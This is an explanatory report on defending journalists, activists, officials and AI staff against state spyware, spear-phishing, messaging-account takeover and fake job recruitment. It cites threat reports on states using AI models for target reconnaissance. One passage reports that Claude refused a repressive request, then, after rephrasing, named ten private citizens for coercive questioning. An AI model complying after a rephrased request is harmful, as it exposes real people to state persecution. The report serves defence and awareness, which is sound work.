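# Protecting high-risk users and AI developer staff from state-sponsored spyware and targeted social engineering

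## Who counts as a high-risk user

A high-risk user is someone whose work, contacts or access to information make them a likely target of state-sponsored hacking. Governments and hacking groups that work for them break into the phones, computers and accounts of particular people, including journalists, activists, lawyers, officials, academics and engineers. According to security agencies, attackers commonly study a person through public sources, then trick them into handing over a password or installing something harmful, and often finish by putting spyware on a device.

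High-risk users are a small share of hacking victims. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that attacks purely for espionage made up 4% of the total, while at least 52% were for financial gain. Ordinary security advice is therefore designed to stop criminals who will move on to an easier target if the first attempt fails. A state that wants one particular exile's messages can't switch to an easier target, but it can keep trying for months and spend far more than a criminal buyer would pay for the messages.

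### Basic terms

Malware is software written to act against the owner of the device it runs on. Spyware is malware that collects data, such as location, messages or sound from the microphone. One way to get malware onto a device is to use an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in legitimate software. Software makers fix flaws through updates, and once a flaw is fixed, exploits for it work only on devices without the update. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the maker has a fix, so even a fully updated phone is vulnerable. In a zero-click attack, the exploit works without the owner tapping a link or doing anything else.

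Attackers can also target the person through social engineering, which means deceiving someone into giving up information, access or money. Phishing does this through messages that pose as coming from a trustworthy source, and spear-phishing is phishing written for one person or a small group. *Cyber security guidance for high-profile individuals*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the typical spear-phisher as someone who pretends to be an acquaintance and asks for sensitive information or urgent action.

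Multifactor authentication limits the damage from a stolen password. It requires at least two kinds of proof at sign-in, drawn from something the user knows (a password), has (a phone or a physical key) or is (a fingerprint). Some methods are much stronger than others. An attacker can intercept a code sent by text message or persuade the user to type it into a fake page, so NCSC New Zealand encourages people at risk to use passkeys and security keys.

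### The joint guidance of May 2024

On 14 May 2024, ten agencies from six countries published *Mitigating Cyber Threats with Limited Resources* (2024), a guide for charities, activists, journalists and similar groups. The US civilian cyber defence agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote it with the FBI, the intelligence office of the US Department of Homeland Security, and agencies in Canada, Estonia, Finland, Japan and the United Kingdom. Most of the guide advises organisations and individuals, with a shorter list of requests to software makers.

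The guide grew out of a diplomatic commitment to hold talks on protecting civil society from foreign governments. CISA's *Defending Democracy and Standing Up for Civil Society* recounts that the United States and Britain made the commitment at the 2023 Summit for Democracy and brought in six more countries that September. When CISA announced the guide, Jen Easterly, its director at the time, said it was needed because civil society groups often lack both information about threats and the means to act on it. In The Record's *Civil society under increasing threats from 'malicious' state cyber actors, US warns*, John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, said the hackers who go after governments and Fortune 500 companies also go after activists, who typically cannot afford the same tools. He added that democracies had been "achingly slow" to notice,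 and that diaspora members who reported such problems to the local police were often met with puzzlement.

In their guide, CISA and its partners name Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as the main sources of this targeting. All four governments routinely deny such operations, and no court has tested the agencies' assessment. The agencies also base the list on "industry reporting", meaning what security companies have looked for and published, and many of the companies they cite are American. They add that, according to think-tank research, numerous other countries use similar methods against dissenters. One of the five hacking groups they profile, the Syrian Electronic Army, has no tie to any of the four governments.

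None of the ten agencies appears to have withdrawn the guide's advice, although CISA has put its announcement of the guide under the heading "Archived Content", with a warning that archived material may not reflect current policy or programmes. CISA's announcement of its webpage for high-risk communities carries the same warning, but the webpage itself, CISA's *High-Risk Communities*, was online in November 2025 without an archive label. CISA's *Cybersecurity Resources for High-Risk Communities*, a catalogue of free tools, still included the guide in September 2025. In August 2026 Canada's cyber agency was hosting the full text of the guide, CISA's *Mitigating cyber threats with limited resources*, also without a label. The archiving seems to apply to old press releases.

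The American programme behind the guide has fared worse. The news items on its webpage date from 2023 and 2024. The programme came out of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the CISA unit that works with private companies. In July 2025 a support contract with one firm lapsed, and a person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive that the number of the firm's contractors in the unit had fallen from more than 100 to 10. The Trump administration also proposed cutting CISA's budget by $495 million and its workforce by nearly 30% in fiscal year 2026, according to TechTarget, though CISA's executive director, Bridget Bean, said the agency could still do its job. The guide is best read as sound advice from 2024 that nobody has withdrawn or visibly updated.

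### Three definitions and three people

CISA and its partners define a high-risk community as one that faces a high level of threat and has little capacity to defend itself. They apply the term to civil society, including nonprofits, faith groups, think tanks, academics, journalists, dissidents and diaspora organisations. Low capacity means lacking internal IT support and basic protections such as prompt updates and multifactor authentication, and depending on insecure channels. The agencies also take into account the need to keep a public profile, as activists must do to campaign.

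The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026) says a person may be at high risk if their work or public status gives them "access to, or influence over, sensitive information" that could interest an attacker. This definition has no test of capacity. NCSC's *Cyber security for high-risk individuals* (2024) mentioned only access, and gave politics, academia, journalism and the law as examples. The 2026 wording adds influence and also mentions access to important people, which would include a minister's diary secretary who never sees a secret document.

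NCSC New Zealand uses the term "high-profile individual" and explains it mostly by listing roles: elected representatives, senior public servants, people who govern major listed companies, academics and advisers with expertise in a geostrategic area, and prominent members of a diaspora. The list is open-ended, and anyone who worries that a state might target them for their role, influence or activities should follow the agency's advice.

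These definitions agree on a good many people. They come apart over an exiled activist, a minister and a company engineer.

An activist who fled abroad and now runs a small news channel for fellow exiles is the kind of person the American definition was made for, because they face a hostile government without an IT department. New Zealand's list includes such a person if they are prominent enough in the diaspora. The NCSC's British definition fits less well, because the activist may hold nothing that a government would classify, although their contact list may be worth more to the state they fled than a policy paper. Guidance from another British body, the National Protective Security Authority, covers this case better. Its *Personal Safety and Security for High-Risk Individuals* (2024) counts a public stance on a contentious issue as a sign of high risk, along with hostile attempts to stop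 someone's lawful activities. British practice is also broader than the NCSC's definition. The UK government's *What to do if you think you are the victim of transnational repression* directs victims to NCSC services that include a personal alert when the agency learns of an incident affecting a registered account.

Britain and New Zealand both count elected politicians among the main high-risk users, and the NCSC advises every member of parliament that they are a high-profile individual. The American definition excludes ministers because they are not part of civil society and have government security staff. That is reasonable for a minister's office computer but much less so for the minister's own phone. The NCSC points out that personal accounts may look like easier targets to an attacker. Because the American test is based mainly on what an organisation can afford, it can miss a weakly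 protected person inside a strongly protected institution.

The engineer at a wealthy technology company is the hardest to classify. They fail the American test of low capacity because their employer has a security team. They plainly have access to sensitive information, which meets the British test, though engineering is not among the NCSC's examples. New Zealand's list names company directors and experts in "advanced research" but no ordinary technical staff, so the engineer could qualify only because the list is open-ended. The same uncertainty applies to AI developer staff.

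Agencies use the definition of a high-risk user to decide whom to help. Limiting it to people with little capacity to protect themselves makes sense for giving free tools to those who could not buy them. But capacity is a poor guide to whom a state will attack, so only threat should count when identifying likely targets.

### What states want

States target high-risk users mainly to control critics, according to CISA and its partner agencies. In transnational repression, a government pursues people beyond its borders to silence or punish them. Digital transnational repression does this through devices and networks, and the agencies list its purposes as intimidation, harassment, coercion and surveillance. They describe a group they call Earth Empusa, which they identify as sponsored by the Chinese state, as watching Uyghur activists and journalists in Turkey, Kazakhstan, the United States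 and elsewhere. According to IBM research that they cite, a group linked to Iran broke into the personal webmail and social media accounts of people in the Iranian reformist movement between August 2020 and May 2021, ahead of the June 2021 presidential election. Surveillance can also intimidate, because people who suspect that a government reads their messages may stop writing them, and so may the people they write to.

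States target other people for what they know. Velvet Chollima, the guide's name for a group linked to North Korea, concentrates on journalists who cover the Korean peninsula and researchers in East Asian policy. The agencies treat this as part of the same campaign against democratic values, but reading a policy analyst's mail to learn what Washington may do next is ordinary espionage, which works best if the analyst carries on undisturbed.

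States also target people to obtain technology. Microsoft (2025) lists AI, quantum technologies, biotechnology and defence among the sectors most at risk from states that recruit or place insiders, who misuse their legitimate access. The company says China and Russia have both used academic and professional ties to find such people. Governments differ in their aims. Summarising Microsoft's 2026 report, Adnkronos' *L’AI porta il cyberconflitto a velocità macchina* (2026) describes China as focused on political, technological and industrial espionage, Russia on Ukraine and its supporters, Iran on Israel and the United States, with influence campaigns alongside the spying, and North Korea on raising money as well as gathering intelligence.

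### Naming the attacker

Statements of this kind depend on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack. Analysts first group intrusions that share servers, code or habits, and name the presumed group behind them. According to CISA and its partners, companies and governments do this separately and by different methods, so one group may have many names, and the groups that two firms identify may only partly overlap. Their guide lists the Iranian-linked group in the reformist case as Charming Kitten, with eight aliases. Many names include APT, short for "advanced persistent threat", a term for well-resourced state-sponsored groups that try to stay inside a network for a long time.

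Linking a group to a government is a further inference, and linking it to a particular agency or to named people requires even more. Analysts' wording usually shows how much they are prepared to claim. In its April 2026 alert, the NCSC attributed attacks on WhatsApp, Messenger and Signal users to "Russia-based actors", which is a claim about location. It also described Star Blizzard, a group it had reported on before, as an actor of the FSB, Russia's security service, and so made a claim about who controls the group. The 2024 guide uses looser terms, describing groups as "linked to", "affiliated with" or "associated with" a government, and gives no level of confidence for any of them.

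Governments sometimes back an attribution with legal action. Computer Weekly's *NCSC reaffirms guidance for those at risk of Chinese state hacking* reports that in March 2024 Britain and the United States imposed sanctions on hackers from APT31, a group they tie to the Chinese state, and the United States announced indictments. China rejected the accusations. Governments can impose sanctions without a trial, and an indictment contains charges that prosecutors still have to prove. Microsoft reports that states increasingly run insider operations through cyber mercenaries, criminal syndicates and front organisations, which makes it harder to tell who gave the order. The attacker's identity makes little difference to which protections a targeted person needs, but it may matter a lot for the safety of their relatives at home.

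### How often it happens

Nobody has a good count of the high-risk users who are targeted. The 2024 guide cites several figures from 2023. Microsoft ranked NGOs and think tanks second among the targets of state-sponsored actors, behind the IT sector, and CrowdStrike knew of five state-sponsored groups that targeted think tanks and eleven that were potential threats to NGOs. But CISA and its partners warn that threats to these communities are poorly measured. Security companies see attacks largely through the products they sell, which a three-person newsroom in exile rarely owns, so their figures probably undercount the people the guide was written to protect.

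Newer figures do not continue the old series. In 2025 Microsoft placed NGOs and think tanks third among the targets of Russian state hackers, after government and after research and education, according to Moldova Live's *Microsoft: Russian Cyberattacks in 2025 Targeted Ukraine and NATO States*. Microsoft's 2026 ranking, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (2026), puts government first with 27% of attacks, IT second with 17%, and research and academia third with 14%. That ranking combines attacks by criminals and states, so it is not evidence that spies have lost interest in NGOs.

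The most detailed recent data on civil society come from Cloudflare (2026), which protects more than 3,400 civil society web domains for free. Between February 2025 and January 2026, it recorded 38.5 billion malicious requests against them. Nearly 82% belonged to denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic until it slows or fails. These groups' websites also faced attempts to exploit their flaws at more than seven times the rate for other Cloudflare customers. For journalism sites run from exile, nearly 5% of all requests were malicious, almost four times the rate for journalism organisations overall, although a few sites received most of those requests.

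Cloudflare's email data are more directly relevant to the targeting of individuals. Nearly 10% of the messages it processed for civil society contained possible phishing material, and almost a third of the malicious ones had passed standard checks on the sender. The sample is small, at just over 70 organisations. Cloudflare also does not separate state attacks from criminal ones, and because it protects websites and work email, it cannot see spear-phishing messages sent to private accounts or spyware on phones. Cloudflare's figures are good evidence that civil society receives more hostile traffic than its other customers do, but they cannot show how many people states have targeted.

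## How states research a target before an attack

Pre-operational research, which security frameworks call reconnaissance, is the gathering of information about a target before an attack. For example, an analyst might read an activist's website and note who stands next to her in photographs. The attack starts only when someone uses those notes to get into an account, a device or a network, which the frameworks call initial access. Reading public pages gives the target almost nothing to notice, so the first sign of the research is often a message that mentions things a stranger should not know.

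Attackers can use data stolen in one attack to research targets for the next. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from the company's investigations into abuse of its Claude models. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels. It combined stolen guest records with data from guests' devices to decide whom to pursue further, and was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone makers.

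### What attackers use the research for

In their 2024 guidance, CISA and its partners list three uses for this research, one of which is deciding what to look for once inside. An attacker who knows that a charity interviews former prisoners, for example, might go straight for the names of witnesses.

Attackers use AI models to choose whom to deceive, who is often not the person whose secrets they want. According to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers have asked AI models to map the hierarchy of departments in large companies, especially finance, internal security and human resources, and to list the companies' outside partners. Google says this helps them tailor phishing messages to staff who have administrator rights or can reach sensitive data.

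Finally, they use it to learn about devices and networks, including operating systems and IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network. An exploit usually works only on certain products and versions, so an attacker who knows which ones a target uses can prepare the right exploit. Google describes one case in which an attacker tried to find out the exact make and model of a target's computer and asked an AI model for photographs of the person using it. Google does not say who the attacker was or whether the attempt worked.

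### The reconnaissance techniques

CISA and its partners take their list of techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. The catalogue groups techniques by the attacker's purpose, which it calls a tactic. The guidance uses version 14 and lists seven entries under the reconnaissance tactic.

| Entry in the catalogue | What it can yield |
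|---|---|
| Gather Victim Org Information | What the organisation does, how it is structured and whom it works with |
| Search Open Websites/Domains | Staff pages, publications, press releases and event programmes |
| Social Media (part of the entry above) | Interests, acquaintances, opinions and travel |
| Gather Victim Identity Information | Names and email addresses, and sometimes passwords |
| Gather Victim Host Information | A device's operating system, settings and IP address |
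| Gather Victim Network Information | Domain names, IP addresses and the layout of the network |
| Phishing for Information | Passwords or other sensitive facts that the target supplies |

The entries overlap because some are places the attacker searches (websites and social media) and others are kinds of information the attacker hopes to find there (organisation, identity, device and network details). One staff page can therefore fall under several entries.

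Phishing for information, unlike the other reconnaissance techniques, requires the attacker to contact the target. It counts as reconnaissance because the message is meant to obtain information, whereas a message meant to run malware counts as initial access. CISA and its partners report that Velvet Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, has done this with a fake copy of Google's login page, and has also researched targets' missions, interests and professional contacts. Once a victim has typed in a password, the group needs only to log in, so for a defender the fake page is already part of the attack, even though the catalogue classes it as reconnaissance.

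MITRE has revised the catalogue several times since, releasing version 19 on 28 April 2026 and version 19.2 in August. The changes that MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) describes as the biggest are outside reconnaissance, and the main one splits the category for evading defences into two. The security company SCYTHE highlights new techniques that are more relevant here, including "Query Public AI Services", "Generate Content" and "Social Engineering", and says they reflect attackers' use of AI tools in documented operations. The 2024 list still describes what attackers want to know, but it has no entry for querying AI chatbots.

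### An invented example

Ana Reyes, an imaginary researcher, studies shipping sanctions at a small think tank. A conference page lists her as a speaker on a panel in March, along with the chair and the other speakers. An attacker who reads the page learns when Reyes will be expecting emails from people she barely knows.

Reyes's employer publishes a staff list that gives her job title and the name of the colleague who arranges events. The list leaves out her email address but includes those of three colleagues, all in the form firstname.surname, so anyone can work out hers.

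After the panel, Reyes posts a photograph of herself with another speaker and thanks him for his question about insurance records, which she says she is still trying to find. Her laptop is on the table with the maker's logo showing.

All of this information is public, and none of it was careless to publish. Together, it is enough for a believable email. Two days later, an attacker could write to Reyes as the other speaker, say how much he enjoyed the panel, and offer a file of insurance records. The attacker would get the sender and the timing from the conference page, her address from the staff list, and a reason for her to open the file from her post. The logo would also show which kind of computer to prepare for. Without the post, the attacker could still have posed as the organisers and asked about her travel expenses, but that message would have been easier to ignore.

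### How states use AI models for this research

Gathering such details about one person is easy, but doing it for hundreds of people used to require a staff of analysts. Google (2025) reported in November that state-sponsored actors from North Korea, Iran and China were trying to use AI throughout their operations, starting with reconnaissance. AI companies can observe this stage unusually directly because they can see what people ask their models. Their claims about who was asking are untested in court, and the accused governments usually deny involvement.

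The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the closest link between research and attack. A group called UNC6418 used Google's Gemini model to look for email addresses and account credentials. Soon afterwards, Google saw the group send phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Google has not tied UNC6418 to any government. It does say that the Iranian government backs APT42, and that this group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the person to respond. The evidence is weaker for Temp.HEX, a group that Google places in China. Temp.HEX compiled details on individuals, including some in Pakistan, and later included similar targets there in a campaign, but Google did not see the group attack anyone as a direct result of the research.

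OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small set of accounts, probably from China, that asked ChatGPT about presenters at the US broadcaster Voice of America, including their past interviews and interests. The same accounts drafted emails offering paid consulting work to US state officials and policy analysts. For one draft, the user uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile and told ChatGPT to use them to personalise the email. OpenAI found no evidence of replies and could not establish whether anyone had sent the emails.

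Anthropic's report describes larger cases. An actor linked to Iran built a tool around Claude that took an existing list of names and filled in profiles of hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. In an operation that Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government, one operator compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong practitioners and Taiwanese Christians. The files recorded birth and immigration dates, and a standard template covered anything that might serve as leverage. The operator also collected floor plans of religious venues.

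This kind of research can also serve purposes other than hacking. Another actor based in China fed conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels into Claude to find people who might inform on Uyghur fighters in Syria. It looked for money trouble, disillusionment and relatives still living in Xinjiang. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that this actor was a contractor for Chinese state security. In a separate case, a user Anthropic links to a local state security bureau in China asked for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

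### How much the models help

No company has published a measurement of how much AI improves this research. Anthropic judges "uplift", the extra harm that an actor can do with AI, by speed, scale and depth, but it gives no figure for the research stage. It comes closest when it says that the Chinese religious affairs unit once needed many teams of analysts and now produces thousands of investigations a month from a single office. Anthropic does not say how many the unit produced before or how good the new ones are.

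Other assessments are more cautious. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concluded that a phishing group whose work matched Chinese intelligence priorities had mainly sought "incremental efficiency". The group had also looked into using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to compile lists of email targets automatically from web pages, though OpenAI could not tell whether it went ahead. Google wrote in February 2026 that it had not yet seen state-sponsored groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI. These judgments are compatible with Anthropic's cases, most of which came later. In the research stage, the models mostly save labour in finding material that a patient analyst could have found. That still increases the risk to minor targets, because a state that would never have spent a week of an analyst's time researching a particular exile may be willing to spend a few minutes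 of computer time.

The published cases are a poor guide to how common the practice is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable ones, and each company sees only how its own products are used. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that Chinese covert operations favour Chinese models that they run on their own machines, where American companies can't monitor or ban them.

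The companies also cannot rely on their models to refuse. A request for someone's career history looks the same whether it comes from a recruiter, a biographer or a spy. Even a plainly repressive request may succeed on a second attempt. Anthropic reports that Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a user linked to a Chinese police academy. After the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring.

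### Does it help to publish less?

CISA and its partners advise people at risk to limit public information about themselves, be careful on social media, and ask friends and family to share less. They cite no test of this advice. They also accept that activists need a public profile, and the advice conflicts with that need.

Two failed searches that OpenAI described in 2025 suggest that asking ChatGPT does not uncover facts that nobody has published. One user, apparently linked to a Chinese government entity, asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government. Another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave both users only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organisers. A state can still try to get unpublished facts by hacking or through informants.

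However, the advice is too late or impractical for much of the information attackers use. APT42 needed only a biography, which almost every speaker and author has to provide. OpenAI's 2026 report on influence operations mentions accounts that asked for public information about Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". His work depends on people being able to find his X account, so he cannot withdraw from public view without giving up that work.

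Other people also publish facts about a target. According to Anthropic, an actor linked to Iran compiled a list of US military personnel by collecting names from the captions of public photographs. The people named probably did not write those captions. Asking relatives to post less is sensible, but it would have done little for the Uyghurs whose families were still in Xinjiang, because a government has its own records of the people who live under its rule.

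Old data is even harder to withdraw. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist, with no reported link to a state, who loaded tens of millions of stolen records into a search engine. The records included national health identifiers and data from breaches of the justice system. Visitors could search by name for people connected with a political movement. Anthropic says that one person built the whole platform, so a state agency could presumably do the same. Deleting a social media account doesn't remove anything from such a collection. People can't change their date of birth after a leak, though they can change a password and, with some trouble, a phone number.

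The best facts to withhold are those that would help an attacker and do nothing for the person's work. Reyes has to publish her name, field and papers, but she does not have to announce trips in advance, show which laptop she uses or say publicly which records she is looking for. Her employer needs a public contact address, but it can leave out who administers its computers. A journalist who wants tips from strangers can publish one email address and keep another, unpublished one for signing in to accounts. A warning about those accounts that arrives at the public address is then suspicious. Nobody has measured how many attacks such steps prevent, but they take little effort, and the UNC6418 case shows how quickly an address can become a target once an attacker finds it.

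Much information about a target will stay public, so a correct detail in a message is not evidence of who sent it. The email to Reyes mentions a question that someone did ask her, but anyone who read her post could have written that email. She can check whether the other speaker sent it by calling them on a number she did not get from the email.

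## Social engineering by message, false identity and job offer

Someone posing as a fellow speaker could email Ana Reyes a link to a fake login page, send her a file that installs malware, or start a friendly exchange about her work. All three are social engineering. The fake page steals her login, the file gives the attacker control of her computer, and the exchange gets information from Reyes herself, perhaps without her ever learning who reads her answers. A passkey or security key can defeat the fake page, and updates may block some malware, but device settings can't stop her from answering the attacker's questions.

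The US House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party has dealt with all three tactics. In January 2025, attackers posing as a Chinese state-owned company emailed its staff and tried to steal their Microsoft 365 logins, according to SecureWorld's *China-Linked APT41 Targets U.S. Trade Policy Stakeholders in Cyber Espionage*. That summer, hackers impersonated the committee's chairman to send harmful files to other organisations. The following winter, a supposed consultant offered one of the committee's aides money for information.

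### Building trust before the attack

Groups that spy on civil society often begin with a harmless message. CISA and its partner agencies say that Velvet Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, poses as a journalist seeking an interview or an academic running a survey. If the target replies, the group sends a few more ordinary emails before sending a link or an attachment, which usually hides malware that lets the group monitor the target's communications.

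The early emails contain nothing for a spam filter to detect. By the time the file arrives, the target is expecting something from someone they have already talked to. High-risk users such as reporters and policy researchers can't ignore such approaches, because their jobs require them to answer strangers.

Attackers pose as people the target would be glad to hear from. MITRE ATT&CK's *Social Engineering* (2026) records that Velvet Chollima, listed there under its alias Kimsuky, has posed as a foreign adviser, an embassy employee, a think tank employee and a Japanese diplomat. Star Blizzard, which Britain attributes to Russia's FSB, has registered email accounts in the names of experts in the target's field.

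Mustang Panda, a group that CISA and its partners tie to China, relies more on references to current events and altered copies of legitimate or stolen documents. In January 2022 its emails to European targets carried a decoy European Commission report and a link to an EU press release on human rights. The group mainly tries to install remote access trojans, programs that look harmless but let someone else control the computer. It has stayed in some networks undetected for long periods. The agencies say it also tries to damage its targets' reputations, so embarrassing private emails may be as useful to it as secrets.

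Charming Kitten, a group the agencies associate with the Iranian government, poses as journalists or NGO employees on several kinds of online platform. It talks to targets until they trust it enough to open a file or link. In May 2020, IBM researchers found 40 gigabytes of the group's training videos, which showed how to extract data from well-known email services.

Velvet Chollima has set victims' email accounts to forward messages automatically, so it keeps receiving them even after a new password locks it out of the account. Victims therefore need to check their forwarding rules as well as change their passwords.

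### TA415 and the false congressman

In July and August 2025, a group that the security company Proofpoint calls TA415 emailed specialists in trade, economic policy and US-China relations. According to Proofpoint's *Going Underground*, the group first posed as the US-China Business Council and invited people to a closed-door briefing. It then posed as John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee, and asked for comments on a draft bill to impose sanctions on China. Proofpoint saw the emails go to government bodies, think tanks and universities. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Republican Lawmaker, Panel Says* (2025) reports the committee's statement that law firms, business organisations and at least one foreign government had also received emails in Moolenaar's name.

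Anyone who read the sender's address closely could tell that the emails were fake. The address contained Moolenaar's name and "mail.house.gov", but only before the @ sign. The part after the sign, which shows who provides the account, belonged to Zoho, a public email service. A second address used Outlook and misspelt "mail" as "maii". A busy reader could easily miss these signs on a phone, which may show only the sender's name.

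The emails linked to a password-protected archive on a commercial file-sharing service. When the target opened a shortcut inside it, a hidden script ran and a corrupt PDF appeared, which the target might have dismissed as a damaged file. The script set up a remote connection through Visual Studio Code, a Microsoft tool for programmers, and sent the attackers the code they needed to use the connection. They could then read files and run commands on the computer. Proofpoint believes that TA415 uses legitimate tools and services to blend in with normal traffic, which makes its activity harder for security software to spot.

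Proofpoint attributes the campaign to TA415 with high confidence, based on the group's servers, methods and choice of targets. It calls the group state-sponsored and says it overlaps with the group others call APT41. US prosecutors indicted members in 2020 and alleged that the group works as a private contractor in Chengdu named Chengdu 404. Some of those charged had reportedly claimed links to China's Ministry of State Security. SecureWorld reports that the Chinese embassy denied the allegations about the 2025 emails.

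It is unclear whether the deception worked. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to the FBI and the director of national intelligence to ask whether hackers had broken into any organisation by impersonating a member of Congress (Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). He asked for the answer in a classified briefing.

### Calls and texts from false officials

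Impersonators of American officials also use text messages and cloned voices. The FBI's December 2025 public notice, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, describes people posing since at least 2023 as members of Congress and as White House, cabinet and state officials. Their targets include officials' relatives and acquaintances. Krishnamoorthi cites a Washington Post report that someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted at least five officials, including three foreign ministers.

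These impostors move much faster than Velvet Chollima. They text briefly about a subject the target knows well and almost immediately ask to continue on an encrypted app such as Signal. There they may offer a meeting with the president or mention a seat on a company's board. Eventually they ask for a money transfer, a copy of a passport, an introduction to an acquaintance, or a code that lets them copy the target's contact list. The contacts can then become the next targets.

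The FBI does not attribute this activity to a state. Requests for money suggest fraud, while questions about trade and security negotiations suggest espionage. More than one group may be using the same script.

Some of the FBI's advice is already weak. The FBI tells people to look for distorted hands, odd shadows and delays in a caller's voice, but admits that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one and that AI-generated content is often hard to identify. Its other suggestions don't depend on spotting a fake. People contacted by someone claiming to be an official can find that official's number independently and call it, and families can agree on a secret word.

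### How attackers take over Signal and WhatsApp accounts

Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption. The sender's device scrambles each message, and only devices on the recipient's account can unscramble it, so anyone who intercepts the message on the way cannot read it. However, an attacker who gets their own device onto the account can read the messages it receives without breaking the encryption.

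In March 2026 the FBI and CISA warned that hackers associated with Russian intelligence were targeting messaging accounts around the world. Their *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) says that the hackers accessed thousands of individual accounts but did not compromise the apps or their encryption. The targets included current and former US officials, military personnel, political figures and journalists. Russia routinely denies such operations.

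When someone sets up their account on a new phone, the app sends a code to their phone number. In one method, the attacker starts this set-up with the victim's number and then tricks the victim into passing on the code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing*, victims in the Netherlands, some of them government employees, typically received a message from a supposed Signal chatbot that asked for their verification code or PIN. Attackers can also disguise a message as a security warning. A sample in a June 2026 update from the FBI and CISA opens by mentioning recent attempts to hack the app's users.

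The other method exploits a feature that lets people read their messages on a computer as well as a phone. The owner normally links the computer by scanning a QR code. An attacker can send such a code disguised as, for example, an invitation to join a group, and a victim who scans it links the attacker's device to the account. The victim's phone keeps working as before, whereas moving the account to a new phone usually signs the victim out, so they can tell that something is wrong.

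The Dutch intelligence service AIVD explains in *Russia targets Signal and WhatsApp accounts in cyber campaign* (2026) that intruders can read a victim's incoming messages, including those in group chats. One member's mistake therefore exposes what everyone else in the group writes. The intruder can also message those people from a real account that they trust. The Dutch services think Signal has become a target because its reputation for security attracts government users with sensitive things to discuss.

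The UK's NCSC recommends turning on Registration Lock, a Signal setting that requires a PIN as well as the verification code to move an account, though it fails if the victim gives away both. The NCSC also recommends checking the list of linked devices, which can reveal one that an attacker has added, and looking for contacts who appear twice in a group, since one may be an impostor. Disappearing messages, another of its recommendations, reduce what an intruder can find. The FBI reminds users that genuine support staff never ask for a verification code inside the app.

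### Job offers from false consultancies

Some targets give the information away for a fee. In June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that Chinese military intelligence was recruiting people through job websites. FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, the American edition of the bulletin, explains the process:

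1. A false consultancy, think tank or recruitment firm advertises for an analyst on a site such as LinkedIn, Indeed or Upwork. It ranks applicants by how likely they are to have access to sensitive information.
2. If there is an interview, it takes place online. The recruiter may ask about contacts in government or, for military applicants, about their unit and base.
3. The applicant writes a trial report on a broad subject such as trade or China's relations with another country.
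4. The recruiter says that the client needs more privileged information for further reports. At some point the conversation also moves to an encrypted app.
5. The recruit receives between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per report, often from the account of someone they have never met, with more on offer for more sensitive material.

The first report can be innocent. By the time the recruiter asks for something improper, the writer has accepted money, may have signed a contract and might not want to lose the work. Reports that contain no secrets are also useful to the client. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026) points out that even a small piece of unclassified information can become harmful once someone combines it with more sensitive reporting.

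A week after the bulletin, the FBI seized 13 websites. According to the Justice Department, they belonged to fake consultancies that had recruited current and former US government and military employees since November 2023. The people behind the firms allegedly used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, had recruits sign confidentiality agreements, and used cryptocurrency to hide the source of payments. Prosecutors also say the firms persuaded US officials to sell sensitive information, according to Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026).

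These allegations come from an affidavit supporting the seizure warrants, and the Justice Department's announcement names no defendant. It notes that the alleged conspirators deny that any foreign government was involved. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim of a Chinese espionage threat "entirely fabricated", as quoted in Ky Free Press' *FBI seizes websites tied to alleged China intelligence*.

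In November 2026 CNN reported that the operation might be much larger. CNN interviewed 12 people whom suspicious recruiters had approached. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told CNN that he had found more than 100 other domains resembling the seized ones. Many were still active months after he first reported them in November 2025, according to NDTV. Resemblance is weaker evidence than shared servers, which linked one further firm to a seized site. US officials have not confirmed that all the domains are fronts for Chinese intelligence. The embassy told CNN that it was unfamiliar with the matter and opposed "vilifying China".

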